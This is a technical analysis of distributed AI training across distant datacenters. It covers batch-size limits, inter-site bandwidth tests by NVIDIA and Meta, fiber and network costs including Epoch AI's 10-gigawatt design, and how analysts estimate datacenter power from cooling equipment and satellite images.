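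D = D_min × (1 + B / B_crit),

where D is the number of training tokens needed to reach a given quality, D_min is the smallest number that could do it, and B_crit is the critical batch size. At the critical size, training takes twice the minimum number of tokens and also twice the minimum number of steps. With batches four times as large, it takes five times the minimum number of tokens and 1.25 times the minimum number of steps. A developer who made that change would do 2.5 times as much computing and save only three eighths of the steps.

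Li and colleagues put the critical batch size of recent large models at tens of millions of tokens. Bergsma and colleagues trained hundreds of small models and found that this size grows with the number of training tokens but not with the number of parameters. According to Epoch AI, it grows roughly with the square root of the amount of data, so four times as much data would allow batches about twice as large.

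Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, found that a related quantity, the batch size that gives the best model for a fixed amount of data, also grew with the data, slightly faster than its square root, and didn't depend on model size. Extended to 15 trillion tokens, roughly what Meta used for Llama 3, his formula gives about 19 million tokens per batch. He also points out that the older equation Bergsma and colleagues use, taken literally, implies that the smallest possible batch is always the most efficient, while experiments show that very small batches do worse. This flaw matters little for training between distant sites, where the temptation is to make batches too large.

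All these formulas come from models far smaller than Gemini or GPT-4.5, so their values for frontier runs are extrapolations. Epoch AI extrapolated a critical size of 1.1 billion tokens for its imagined 10-gigawatt run on 2,000 trillion tokens. Each step would then take about 5 seconds of computing, compared with 0.22 seconds for the exchange. According to *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), the critical size increases during training, so developers often begin with small batches. Early steps are therefore shorter, and a link that is fast enough for most of the run may slow it down at the start.

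The bandwidth between sites has to grow as the sites add chips. If the model and batch stayed the same, ten times as many chips would finish the 9-second step in 0.9 seconds, and the sites would need 27 terabits per second instead of 2.7. Developers usually use extra chips to train a bigger model on more data. The bigger model doesn't reduce the bandwidth needed, because its gradient is bigger too. More data helps by allowing larger batches, but if the critical batch size grows with the square root of the amount of data, a hundred times as much data allows batches only ten times as large.

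### NVIDIA's test between Chicago and Ashburn

In 2025, NVIDIA published the best-documented test of synchronous training over a long distance. Engineers first trained Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters, on 3,072 GPUs in a single Oracle datacenter in Chicago. They then split the job between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away, with 1,536 GPUs at each site. They used the hierarchical all-reduce and overlapped the gradient exchange with computation. Each site also kept a complete copy of the running averages used to update the model, so the updates caused no further long-distance traffic.

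Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) was 51% at the single site and 49% across the two sites. The split run was therefore 96% as fast, so a job that took 100 days in Chicago alone would have taken about 104 days across both sites.

The measured round trip was 21 milliseconds, about twice the 10 milliseconds expected for 1,000 km each way at 5 microseconds per km. The cable probably takes a roundabout route, and equipment along the way adds some delay. Microsoft's link may have a similar overhead, which would make the travel time in the example above 12 milliseconds instead of 6. That would still be a very small part of a step that takes several seconds.

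The test shows that a delay of this size doesn't prevent efficient synchronous training of a large model. It provides much less evidence about the bandwidth needed, because NVIDIA didn't publish the speed of the link. At 16 bits per parameter, each site had to send 5.4 terabits per step, which takes 5.4 seconds at 1 terabit per second and 54 seconds at 100 gigabits per second. NVIDIA also didn't publish the batch size, so we can't work out how long a step took or how much of the exchange could happen during computation. A large batch on a modest number of GPUs would have made the test easy, because longer steps leave more time for the exchange.

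NVIDIA used relatively few GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's Atlanta site has the computing power of 769,000 H100s, roughly 500 times the number of chips NVIDIA used at each end. If a step takes 10 seconds on NVIDIA's setup, a machine 500 times as large would finish it in 0.02 seconds, less than the round trip between the two cities. This exaggerates the difficulty, because a real run at Atlanta's scale would have a larger model, larger batches and a faster link. But the 96% can't be assumed to hold at sites of that size.

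The test also used only two sites joined by one link, so it couldn't show what happens when a dozen sites have to wait for the slowest one. NVIDIA didn't say how long the run lasted. MFU doesn't count time lost to crashes and restarts, so the test doesn't show how reliable the arrangement was.

NVIDIA also has a commercial interest in the result. The post advertises its training software, and by August 2026 NVIDIA's *What networking platform treats regional GPU capacity as one logical training cluster?* was promoting a line of network equipment for joining distant datacenters. The numbers are plausible, since the formula also suggests that the delay should have little effect, but NVIDIA chose the conditions and which of them to publish.

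### Measurements from 2026

Li and colleagues provide evidence from much larger runs at Meta. Since Llama 4, the company has trained models on about 100,000 GPUs across several buildings, with data parallelism between buildings and model parallelism inside them. Only 11.3% of the traffic crossed between buildings. Meta describes its GPU utilization as high but gives no figure. Nearly all messages between buildings arrived within 85 microseconds, compared with 40 inside a building. These delays are typical of buildings at most about 10 km apart, so the runs confirm that this division of work succeeds with 100,000 GPUs, but not that it works over 1,000 km.

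To study longer distances, the researchers connected two small clusters through up to 500 km of spooled fiber. Transfer time generally rose linearly with distance, consistent with the formula. The exception was the largest all-reduce, of 2 gigabytes, which engineers had to tune by hand beyond 100 km.

They also found that pure data parallelism between sites isn't always the best choice. Many recent models are *mixtures of experts*, which send each token through only a few of their specialized parts. The amount of computation per token depends on the parts used, but the gradient covers all of them. According to Epoch AI, Llama 4 Behemoth has 2 trillion parameters and uses 288 billion of them for each token. If the trillion-parameter model in the example used the same fraction, the chips would finish the gradient about seven times sooner, and the sites would need 19 terabits per second to keep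 up instead of 2.7.

Pipeline parallelism avoids this, because the results that pass from one stage to the next don't grow with the number of experts. In a test on 128 GPUs with scarce bandwidth between clusters, a 40-billion-parameter mixture of 128 experts trained 49% faster with pipeline parallelism between the clusters than with data parallelism. With a dense model of 17 billion parameters, data parallelism was 28% faster under the same restriction, though the pipeline overtook it when the batch was much smaller. *GeoPipe* (Zhang, 2025) reports that an improved schedule cut idle time by up to 79% in an experiment with pipeline stages on Huawei chips in different datacenters. Companies that train large mixtures of experts may therefore have a reason to split single copies of a model between sites after all, although Meta used data parallelism between buildings for its largest runs.

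The 2026 work also shows that distance can slow training more than the formula suggests. Li and colleagues simulated a run on 100,000 GPUs and raised the one-way delay between buildings from 50 to 1,000 microseconds, the equivalent of about 200 km of fiber. With data parallelism between the buildings, each step took 7% longer. One extra millisecond would add far less than that to a step of several seconds, so the software probably crossed the link many times per step. The slowdown was especially large in another simulation, with 1,024 GPUs in each data-parallel group. The GPUs passed the gradient around a ring in small pieces, and each piece was held up by the full delay.

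When the simulated network dropped 0.02% of packets (the small units in which a network sends data), the same increase in delay lengthened each step by 30% instead of 7%. The sender detects a loss only after a signal comes back, and under the usual protocol it then resends everything from the missing packet onward. Meta finds that its connections between regions lose packets more than 20 times as often as those inside a building.

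Packets can be lost in the fiber, and also at the destination when a switch receives more data than it can store. Epoch AI treated packet loss as negligible because it calculated from the error rate of optical fiber that a whole exchange over its 4,800 km network would need about one resend. That may be right for the fiber, but it leaves out losses at the switch. In *Avoiding Cross-Datacenter Collective Congestion via Disaggregated Buffering* (2026), Scazzariello, Rotman and colleagues, some of whom work at NVIDIA, simulated an overloaded switch in a transfer between two sites about 1,000 km apart. A 250-megabyte piece of a gradient arrived while eight GPUs at the destination were exchanging data among themselves, and the switch dropped 91% of it. The transfer took 32.5 milliseconds instead of 19.8.

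Distance can also reduce the bandwidth a connection can use. A network card must keep track of each packet it sends until the other end confirms its arrival. According to Li and colleagues, one common NVIDIA card can track 512 packets per connection, or about 2 megabytes, when it spreads them over several routes. With a delay of 1,000 microseconds, this limits each connection to 16 gigabits per second, regardless of how much fiber is available. Engineers can work around the limit by opening more connections or by sending all of a connection's packets along one route.

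These problems seem to be manageable for companies that control the whole network. Scazzariello and colleagues proposed storing the overflowing packets in spare memory at the destination and delivering them once the local traffic had cleared. In their simulations this shortened whole training steps by up to about 5%, which suggests that the collisions had added roughly that much time in the worst case. Sending the same gradient over a link with a tenth of the necessary bandwidth would cause a much longer delay, and buffering at the destination could not make up for it.

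## The dedicated fiber and what it costs

A company that needs more bandwidth between its sites can put better equipment on the fiber it already uses, switch on spare fibers in the same cable, or lay a new cable, which is by far the most expensive choice.

### How a long link works

Optical fiber is a thin strand of glass that carries data as light. Engineers normally use the strands in pairs, one for each direction. At each end, a *transceiver* converts signals from a network switch into laser light and converts incoming light back into electrical signals.

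Lasers of slightly different wavelengths can share a fiber without interfering. A multiplexer combines them at one end of the link, and a second device separates them at the other. A modern transceiver sends 800 gigabits per second on its own wavelength, so 64 of them give one fiber pair 51.2 terabits per second in each direction. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2024 that typical new systems aimed for 20 to 60 terabits per second per pair, and that 152 wavelengths could bring a pair to about 120 terabits. Nokia now advertises equipment for 50 to 75 terabits.

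Transceivers for long links also put more data on each wavelength. Those commonly used inside datacenters vary only the brightness of the light, in four levels, so each pulse carries two bits. Long-distance transceivers also vary the phase of the light wave and use two polarizations at once, which usually gives eight bits per pulse. They need a tunable laser and a special signal processor, which make them expensive.

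For sites less than about 50 km apart, the rest of the link is simple. The transceivers plug straight into the network switches, and a company can either merge their signals onto a few fibers or give each signal its own fiber. Google's three closest sites around Omaha are within this range.

The light fades over longer distances, so an amplifier has to strengthen it every 60 to 100 km. Each amplifier boosts all the wavelengths at once without converting them to electricity. Microsoft's Wisconsin and Atlanta sites are 700 miles apart, and a cable of that length needs 11 to 18 amplifier stations. It also needs a device after every three amplifiers to even out the strength of the wavelengths. On routes of several thousand kilometers, the operator may have to convert the signal to electricity, clean it up and send it out again.

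The amplifiers often stand in small huts with little space or power (Optical Connections, 2026). Many current amplifiers handle only one fiber pair, or one direction, per module. Nokia says amplifying hundreds of pairs at every hut is a challenge, and it sells an amplifier that fits 160 pairs into one rack.

### Trenches and permits

On land, most of the money goes to labor, digging equipment and, in some cities, the right to cross the ground. Patel and colleagues wrote that 1,000 fiber pairs between Phoenix and Dallas would cost only slightly more than 200. The difference is bigger at the prices Epoch AI collected, which are about $53,300 per kilometer to bury a cable and $57 per kilometer for each fiber pair in it. A kilometer with 200 pairs would cost about $65,000 and one with 1,000 pairs about $110,000, so the company would get five times the capacity for 70% more money.

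Companies that dig therefore lay far more fiber than they need, often hundreds or thousands of pairs. Builders of roads, railways and power lines tend to add fiber as a side business, since their crews are already there. As a result, the United States has a lot of unused fiber, especially in cities. A company that acquires some of it only has to add its own equipment.

### Microsoft's 120,000 miles

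*From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says that Microsoft deployed 120,000 miles of dedicated fiber for the AI WAN, some of it newly built and some acquired years earlier and repurposed. According to the post, this increased the company's fiber mileage by more than 25% in one year. The companion post, *Infinite scale*, says instead that Microsoft delivered "over 120,000 new fiber miles across the US last year".

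These descriptions don't quite match, because fiber acquired years ago isn't new and fiber "across the US" may not all be for the AI network. Perhaps Microsoft counts fiber as new when it first uses it, which would also explain how fiber it had owned for years could add to its total.

Neither post defines a mile of fiber. Telecom companies usually distinguish *route miles*, the length of a cable's path, from *fiber miles*, which count every strand in the cable. A 10-mile cable with 100 strands is 10 route miles but 1,000 fiber miles. Microsoft almost certainly counted strands, because 120,000 route miles would be about two and a half times the length of the US interstate highway system, far more than anyone needs to connect a few groups of datacenters.

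If all of this fiber lay between Wisconsin and Atlanta, it would make one 700-mile cable of 171 strands, or about 85 pairs. At 51.2 terabits per second per pair, that cable could carry about 4.4 petabits per second, eleven times the 400 terabits that Scott Guthrie gave for the AI WAN. A 400-terabit link over the same distance would need only eight pairs, or about 11,000 fiber miles. Microsoft must therefore have spread the fiber over many routes, left much of it unused, or both. Ontiveros, Patel and Xie (2025) reported in *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed* that Microsoft planned the AI WAN for over 300 terabits per second, with room to grow beyond 10 petabits. Plenty of spare fiber would allow that growth without new trenches.

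Microsoft's totals vary too much to settle the matter. Slides by Fonte, Gaisin and Subramanian (2025) for a Cisco conference put its whole network at over 225,000 miles of fiber. Converge Digest's *HOTI25*, a report on a talk about the network, gave 275,000 miles for August 2025. Microsoft's *Unlocking the future* later gave more than 500,000. Adding 120,000 miles to 275,000 gives only 395,000, so either the lower figures were out of date or Microsoft changed what it counts.

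### What the 400 terabits refer to

Guthrie gave 400 terabits per second as the upper limit for the whole AI WAN. Microsoft doesn't appear to have published a measured bandwidth for the link between Wisconsin and Atlanta. It said on an earnings call in early 2026 that the AI WAN connects the two sites, but neither of its posts about the superfactory gives a bandwidth.

A post by Nadella supports reading the figure as a total. He wrote in October 2025 that the AI WAN had expanded the company's North American fiber by 40% and added capacity equal to a fifth of its global network (Blockchain.News, *AI WAN Drives 40% Expansion in North American Optical Fiber Network*, 2025). The talk that Converge Digest covered two months earlier put the global network's capacity at over 2 petabits per second, and a fifth of that is about 400 terabits per second. If the match isn't a coincidence, the project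 added about 400 terabits per second across the continent, and any one link has only a share of it.

It may well be a coincidence. *Unlocking the future* puts the long-distance network's capacity at more than 4 petabits per second and Microsoft's "overall capacity" at 18 petabits. Nadella could have meant a fifth of any of these.

How much of the 400 terabits per second runs between Wisconsin and Atlanta makes little difference for a model of ordinary size, though it could matter a great deal for a much larger one. With only a quarter of the total, the two sites would exchange the gradient of a trillion-parameter model in 0.16 seconds instead of 0.04, still a small part of a step that lasts several seconds.

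Google has disclosed even less about its cables and has not published the bandwidth of any link between its sites. Patel and colleagues reported in 2024 that Google was upgrading its sites around Omaha with high-bandwidth fiber. For the industry in general, they expected about 5 petabits per second to be feasible between campuses in one region.

### Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt network

Microsoft hasn't published the cost of the AI WAN either. The most detailed public cost estimate for such a network is for a hypothetical one. In 2025, Epoch AI worked out how a company might train a single model with 10 gigawatts of power if no single location could supply that much.

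Its design puts a datacenter beside each of the 23 gas plants on its list, in an area stretching from Illinois to Philadelphia and Georgia. Together, the datacenters would hold 51,000 Nvidia racks containing 3.7 million GPUs. Running at 30% of their peak speed for 100 days, the GPUs would perform 5 × 10²⁸ operations, 100 times as many as Epoch AI estimated for Grok 4, the largest training run at the time. The hypothetical model would be a mixture of experts with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them used for each token, and would be trained on 2,000 trillion tokens.

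A ring of cable 4,800 km long joins the sites, so each one exchanges data with two neighbors about 200 km away on average. Epoch AI calculated the bandwidth as follows:

1. With 1.1 billion tokens per batch, the run takes about 1.8 million steps. To finish in 100 days, each step can last about 4.8 seconds.
2. Epoch AI allowed the exchange 5% of that time, or roughly 250 milliseconds.
3. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradient is 1.15 petabits. A link of 6 petabits per second in each direction sends it in about 190 milliseconds.
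4. The signal takes another 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the ring, for a total of about 220.

The run would therefore last at most five days longer than on a single site, even if the chips sat idle during the exchange. Light travels faster in hollow-core fiber because it passes through air instead of glass, but this would help very little, since travel time is only about a tenth of the total.

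Six petabits per second is 15 times Guthrie's figure for the entire AI WAN, and the design needs that much on every one of its 23 links. Over a 400-terabit link, the same exchange would take 2.9 seconds. But a cable with 120 fiber pairs can carry 6 petabits, and Epoch AI found that the network ports on the racks at even the smallest site add up to 44 petabits per second. The whole network comes to about $410 million:

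| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Burying the cable | 4,800 km at $53,300 | $256 million |
| Fiber and casing | 4,800 km × 120 pairs at $57 | $33 million |
| Network switches | 23 sites × 236 switches at $21,600 | $117 million |

Building the datacenters would cost about $90 billion, so the network would add less than half of one percent to that. The racks of GPUs would cost another $150 billion.

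### Gaps in the budget

Epoch AI left the amplifiers out of this total because, by its estimate, they would add only $2.4 million to $4.8 million. That estimate looks much too low. Each stretch between neighboring sites needs two or three huts, so the ring needs roughly 50 to 70, each amplifying 120 fiber pairs. The estimate works out to between $300 and $900 per pair at each hut. Epoch AI assumed $500 to $1,000 per kilometer, which may be the price for a single pair. In that case the amplifiers would cost $290 million to $580 million, at least as much as the cable and the digging together.

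The budget also leaves out transceivers. At 800 gigabits per wavelength, each link needs 7,500 at each end, or 345,000 for the whole ring. At more than about $1,200 apiece, they would cost more than everything in the table combined, and at $5,000 they would come to $1.7 billion.

With the higher amplifier figure as well, the network would cost about $2.7 billion. That is 3% of the construction cost, so "less than 1%" is probably wrong. It is still only about 1% of the combined cost of the datacenters and racks, so Epoch AI's broader conclusion that the network is cheap compared with what it connects holds even with a sixfold increase in the network's estimated cost.

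The conclusion would also hold for a longer cable. If real routes made the ring twice as long, the extra trench and fiber would cost $290 million, and the exchange would take about 240 milliseconds, just within Epoch AI's limit. The transceivers would also add little to the electricity bill. Yawei Yin, a network engineer at Microsoft, told an industry forum in 2026 that sending data over long distances can take orders of magnitude more energy than the short connections inside AI systems, according to Converge Digest's *Optica Executive Forum*. But at 30 watts each, all 345,000 transceivers would use about 10 megawatts, a thousandth of the power in the design.

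A more serious omission is that Epoch AI doesn't estimate how long the cable would take to permit and build, though it acknowledges that permits across many states would be complicated to arrange. Its figure for burying cable is a median for underground fiber projects, and a company in a hurry might pay more. Nadella said that Microsoft had added in months as much capacity as it once took 15 years to build, which suggests that a large company can move quickly. But Microsoft could use fiber it already owned, while Epoch AI priced the whole ring as new construction.

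Equipment has become scarce as well. Cloud companies in North America spent 75% more on long-distance optical equipment in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to an IEEE ComSoc blog post about figures from the market research firm Dell'Oro Group. Dell'Oro believes the increase would have been over 100% if manufacturers had been able to keep up. Some manufacturers now quote delivery dates in 2028. One reason for the shortage is that AI sites exchange so much data. Cisco estimates that connecting them takes 14 times the bandwidth of a traditional network between datacenters, according to Optica, a professional society for optics. A company that ordered equipment for Epoch AI's ring today might wait two years for it, even if it had the money and the permits.

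Epoch AI mentions that more links mean more points of failure, but does not estimate what reliability would cost. Yin showed his audience fiber damaged by bullets, arrows, rodents, excavators and landslides, and called such failures inevitable. A second cable along a separate route would protect against many of them, but would add roughly $290 million plus the cost of amplifiers.

The estimate covers a few dozen large sites. Epoch AI notes that spreading the run over 1,000 or more would require a different approach.

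### Whether a dedicated network is practical

Zhang's GeoPipe paper comes to nearly the opposite conclusion, that dedicated networks between sites are impractical because they cost too much and would sit idle too often.

The complaint about idle time is correct even for Epoch AI's own design. Each link sends data for about 190 milliseconds in a step of roughly 5 seconds, so it is in use less than 4% of the time. Usage is this low because Epoch AI assumed the worst case, in which the chips stop computing during the exchange. If the exchange overlapped with the gradient calculation, which takes about two thirds of each step, around 360 terabits per second would be enough, and eight fiber pairs could carry that instead of 120. Epoch AI's estimated cost would fall only from $410 million to about $270 million, though, because the company would still have to dig the same trench.

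An idle cable also costs far less than idle chips. If $240 billion of buildings and racks sits idle 5% of the time, the owner wastes the equivalent of $12 billion of equipment. Spending a few hundred million dollars more on a network that shortens that idle time is clearly worth it, even if the network is then unused for most of every training step.

Dedicated fiber adds proportionally more to the cost of small sites, because the trench costs the same whether it serves 10 megawatts or 10 gigawatts. At Epoch AI's prices, two 10-megawatt datacenters 1,000 km apart would cost about $180 million to construct, and burying a cable between them would cost $53 million, or 30% as much. Leasing existing fiber would be cheaper, but a company with sites this small would still have good reason to avoid a dedicated network and look for methods that work over the connections it has.

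Dedicated fiber is also harder to justify if it sits idle between training runs. A research group or smaller firm that trains a large model once a year would leave its cable unused for months. Microsoft expects to keep the AI WAN busy by using it for its other AI work too.

Epoch AI's numbers therefore apply to a company that puts hundreds of megawatts at every site and trains almost continuously, while Zhang's objection applies to one that connects modest datacenters and trains only occasionally. Microsoft's decision to go ahead is good evidence that a dedicated network can be worth the money for a company of its size, although it had the advantage of already owning part of the fiber.

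## How large the sites are and how outsiders know

Each campus in Google's two main regions and each of Microsoft's two Fairwater sites can power more than 100 megawatts of computing equipment. The companies rarely publish such figures, and most come from Epoch AI, which tracks 99 AI sites with a combined capacity of 15.7 gigawatts.

Epoch AI measures sites by *IT power*, the most electricity that the computing hardware can draw. Cooling and other overhead usually add 20% to 50%. Average consumption is lower, typically 60% to 80% of capacity, because equipment is sometimes idle or under repair.

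### Current sizes

In September 2024, Patel and colleagues described two groups of Google campuses, one around Omaha, with campuses about 15 to 50 miles apart, and one around Columbus, Ohio. Near Omaha, the older, western part of the Council Bluffs campus had close to 300 megawatts and Papillion had more than 250. They expected the four Omaha campuses to reach a gigawatt by 2026 and three in Ohio to do so by the end of 2025.

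Epoch AI now has a page on each site. The estimates below come from *Google Council Bluffs (East)*, *Google Omaha*, *Google Papillion*, *Google Lincoln*, *Google New Albany*, *Google Columbus*, *Google Lancaster*, *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* and the page on Fairwater Wisconsin.

| Site | IT power | Since | Expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council Bluffs, Iowa (eastern buildings) | 237 MW | July 2026 | Land cleared, apparently for two more buildings |
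| Omaha, Nebraska | 237 MW | June 2026 | 395 MW by July 2028 |
| Papillion, Nebraska | 237 MW | August 2024 | Two more buildings under construction |
| Lincoln, Nebraska | 141 MW | May 2026 | 283 MW by October 2027 |
| New Albany, Ohio | 333 MW | October 2025 | Fifth building nearly complete in May 2026 |
| Columbus, Ohio | 303 MW | May 2026 | 386 MW by July 2027 |
| Lancaster, Ohio | 137 MW | October 2025 | None listed |
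| Fairwater Atlanta | 636 MW | June 2026 | None listed for Microsoft |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | 369 MW | April 2026 | 2,263 MW by May 2028 |
| Abilene, Texas (OpenAI) | 824 MW | November 2026 | None listed |

The forecast for the Omaha region was about right. The four campuses in the table add up to 852 megawatts, and the older buildings at Council Bluffs would bring the total to roughly 1.15 gigawatts, though much of that older capacity does ordinary computing. Patel and colleagues also expected Lincoln to become Google's largest single site. Lincoln is still the smallest of the four, but a land-use application lays out seven phases of construction there.

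The three Ohio campuses seem to have grown more slowly than expected. Epoch AI puts them at 686 megawatts at the end of 2025 and 773 now. But *Data Centers 2026*, from the industry newsletter Data Center Richness, cites a SemiAnalysis estimate of over a gigawatt for the area, about half of it for AI. Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis may be counting different buildings.

Fairwater Atlanta had 321 megawatts when it opened, and doubled in June 2026 when two more buildings went into service. Wisconsin still has only one working building. In *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025), Epoch AI projected that the Wisconsin site would use 3.3 gigawatts by late 2027. That figure was probably for the whole facility, including cooling. The newer projection in the table is 2,263 megawatts, or 2.7 gigawatts with Epoch AI's usual 20% added for overhead, so the estimate has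 fallen by less than a fifth and the date has slipped by about half a year.

Abilene is in the table for comparison, since nobody has shown that it takes part in a multi-site run. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts but moved that capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft has taken on the neighboring 900-megawatt site.

### How much power Gemini 2.5 needed

All of these campuses are large compared with the run that trained Gemini 2.5. Epoch AI estimates that it needed 20 to 200 megawatts, with a central value of 40. The calculation starts from its estimate that Google used 2 to 20 pods of 8,960 TPU v5p chips:

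1. A server with four of these chips uses 2,176 watts on average, so the 2,240 servers in a pod use 4.9 megawatts.
2. Peak power is about 1.3 times the average, which makes 6.3 megawatts.
3. Other computing equipment adds 10%, for 7.0 megawatts.
4. Cooling and other overhead add 35%, for 9.4 megawatts per pod.

Two pods would therefore need 19 megawatts and twenty pods would need 188, figures that Epoch AI rounds. These are peak figures for the whole facility, and average consumption would have been about a quarter lower. The average power of a server was measured, but the number of pods and the overheads are estimates. The tenfold range comes from Epoch AI's estimate of the total computation. A run twice as long as the assumed 100 days would have needed half the power.

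The site estimates allow a rough check of Epoch AI's suggestion that all the pods might have been at New Albany. From September 2024 to June 2025, when Google was probably training the model, that campus had two working buildings with the computing power of about 73,000 H100s. That was easily enough for four pods, which are equivalent to about 17,000 H100s, but not for twenty, which are equivalent to 83,000. Papillion could have held twenty if Google had filled it with the right chips. A single campus is therefore possible, but few had room for twenty pods.

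### From cooling fans to megawatts

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, which has to leave the building. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a modern AI rack uses over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary datacenter. Air conditioners can't remove that much heat, so liquid carries it away from the chips, and large machines outside the building or on its roof release it into the air. Analysts can count these machines from above.

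Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a model built from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. An analyst identifies the type of equipment, counts the units and their fans, measures the fans if necessary, and calculates

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead.

The division allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Multiplying the result by 1.2 for companies such as Google, or 1.4 for most others, gives the peak power of the whole facility.

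Epoch AI tested the model on Google's Omaha campus. It counted seven cooling towers at one building, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists a cooling water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which by standard conversions is about 212 megawatts. The two figures nearly match, but Epoch AI lists each Omaha building at 79 megawatts of IT power. Either the 210 megawatts covers several buildings, or Google installed more than twice the cooling it needed.

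When a company discloses the number and type of chips, analysts can estimate power from the chips instead of the cooling equipment. They multiply the number of chips by the server power per chip, then add 14% for other hardware. Epoch AI trusts this method more but can seldom use it.

Permits and grid documents supply some of the missing information. Backup diesel generators need air-quality permits, which list the number of generators and the power each supplies. At Google's Columbus campus, a notice for a new transmission line lists another 100 megawatts from July 2027. Epoch AI assigns all of it to the fifth building and projects that the site's IT power will rise by 83 megawatts, which is the 100 megawatts divided by 1.2.

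Abilene has the best evidence. Figures from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts of total power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147. Crusoe, the company that built the site, had reported 103 megawatts of IT power per building. In September 2026, an Oracle executive told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts, which matches Crusoe's figure of 103 per building.

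The start dates for the last two buildings are more of a guess. Epoch AI estimated that Building 8 would begin operating in early November 2026, because in March it looked roughly as Building 3 had the previous September, seven months before Building 3 began operating in April. But the same page also dates Building 3's start to late May, which would move the estimate for Building 8 to late November.

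### How far off the estimates can be

Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It estimates the Wisconsin site at 369 megawatts, but the true figure could easily be 260 or 520. The cooling model did better in earlier comparisons with other evidence, giving results between 77% and 118% of the reference value, but Epoch AI had adjusted the model using some of the same data.

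Mistaking the type of equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI first mistook the cooling units at Fairwater Wisconsin for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, four times its present figure. That was implausible for a building of that size, and the units turned out to be air-cooled condensers. The model doesn't work on Amazon's standard datacenters because they have no obvious fans outside, even though a single one can house tens of thousands of AI chips.

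Analysts still disagree about the capacity of the Wisconsin site. SynMax's *Thermal Confirms Load at Microsoft's Fairwater MKE04* (2026) reports that a drone with a thermal camera found warm cooling units there in August 2026, good evidence that the building was running, probably at partial load. SynMax, which sells this kind of monitoring, lists the capacity of the first facility as 114 megawatts, less than a third of Epoch AI's figure of 369 megawatts. At the 140 kilowatts per rack that Microsoft gives for Fairwater, 114 megawatts would run about 59,000 GPUs and 369 megawatts about 190,000. Microsoft designed each Fairwater network for hundreds of thousands of GPUs, so Epoch AI's figure seems more likely, unless much of the building is still empty.

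Official documents aren't always reliable either. The regional grid operator was planning for 1,480 megawatts of Microsoft load at Mount Pleasant in 2026, twice the IT power that Epoch AI expects there even in February 2027. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares company announcements with satellite images. Khazna, a datacenter builder in the United Arab Emirates, announced in April 2025 that the steel structures of its Ajman site were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. In Memphis, xAI, the developer of Grok, had permission for 15 gas turbines at its datacenter, but aerial photographs showed 35.

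Images were more useful for estimating the power supply in Memphis. One substation had a known capacity of about 150 megawatts, and another looked roughly the same size. The local utility later confirmed that the second would also supply 150 megawatts.

### Construction in plain view

The sites' existence is not in doubt, because anyone with satellite images could have watched all nine Google and Microsoft sites in the table go up. By Epoch AI's dates, those sites took between 26 and 38 months from the start of land clearing to the opening of the first new building, while Abilene took about 16. During that time, an observer can see bare ground, foundations, steel frames and roofs, followed by cooling equipment, rows of generators and a substation. Once the building is running, vapor may rise from the cooling towers. In January 2026, vapor was coming from five of the seven towers at each of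 two Council Bluffs buildings, and Epoch AI concluded that both buildings were close to full capacity.

A company can remove some of these signs. Microsoft chose a site near Atlanta with a very reliable grid connection so it could do without on-site backup generation for the GPUs. Cooling equipment is harder to hide because it needs open air.

The sites were visible in satellite images, but analysts didn't necessarily discover them that way. Epoch AI launched its public database only in November 2025, so it must have reconstructed much of their history from archives. Analysts also tend to know roughly where to look. Epoch AI learned about Amazon's sites in Mississippi from the *New York Times* and then searched the county for cleared land. It found Amazon and Microsoft sites in New Albany by accident, while looking for one of Meta's. The Federation of American Scientists, though, considers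 satellite images poorly suited to finding unknown datacenters, because even very large ones can look like ordinary industrial buildings.

The linked sites we know about are a selective sample, because they are the ones that companies announced or analysts found. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers only 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. Much of the rest may be in sites under 100 megawatts. Satellite images can't show which model the chips are training, or whether they are exchanging gradients with another campus.

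### Why each site stays large

Companies have good reasons not to build many more, smaller sites, even if connecting distant sites makes this possible in principle. Google's buildings typically have 65 to 140 megawatts each, so a campus with only one is already a large site, and it is cheaper to add the next building there than somewhere else.

Buildings on one campus can share cooling and a grid connection. Patel and colleagues describe a Google campus where a central water system connects three buildings and can remove close to 200 megawatts of heat. Such systems are very efficient, and Google's energy overhead for cooling and other support was only about 10% in 2023. At Abilene, a 200-megawatt substation serves the first two buildings, and Crusoe added a 1-gigawatt substation as the site grew. Epoch AI thinks one 5-gigawatt site might be cheaper than five 1-gigawatt sites, in part because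 it needs approval in only one place.

Buildings on a large campus can also share the cost of staff. Electricians and pipefitters can move from a finished building to the next, and the same technicians and guards can later look after all of them. Abilene had about 3,000 workers on site in July 2025.

The internal network is probably the strongest technical reason to build such large sites. In a Fairwater datacenter, each GPU has an 800-gigabit-per-second connection to the others. For 100,000 GPUs that adds up to 80 petabits per second, 200 times the figure Microsoft has given for its entire AI wide-area network. Many training jobs may continue to fit on one such network. xAI trained Grok 4 on about 100,000 H100 equivalents. Extrapolating from that, Epoch AI expected the largest run two years later to need 2.5 million. Fairwater Wisconsin alone should have 4.5 million by mid-2028.

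### The memory floor

All of these are reasons to prefer large sites. When training uses data parallelism between sites, memory sets the minimum size, because each site must hold at least one full replica of the model.

A common training method takes 16 bytes per parameter. Two are for the working copy of the parameter, two for its gradient, four for a more precise master copy, and four for each of two running averages. (The 10 bytes in Google DeepMind's textbook leave out the gradient and the master copy.) For the 72-trillion-parameter model in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design, this gives

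72 × 10¹² × 16 bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes, or 1.15 petabytes.

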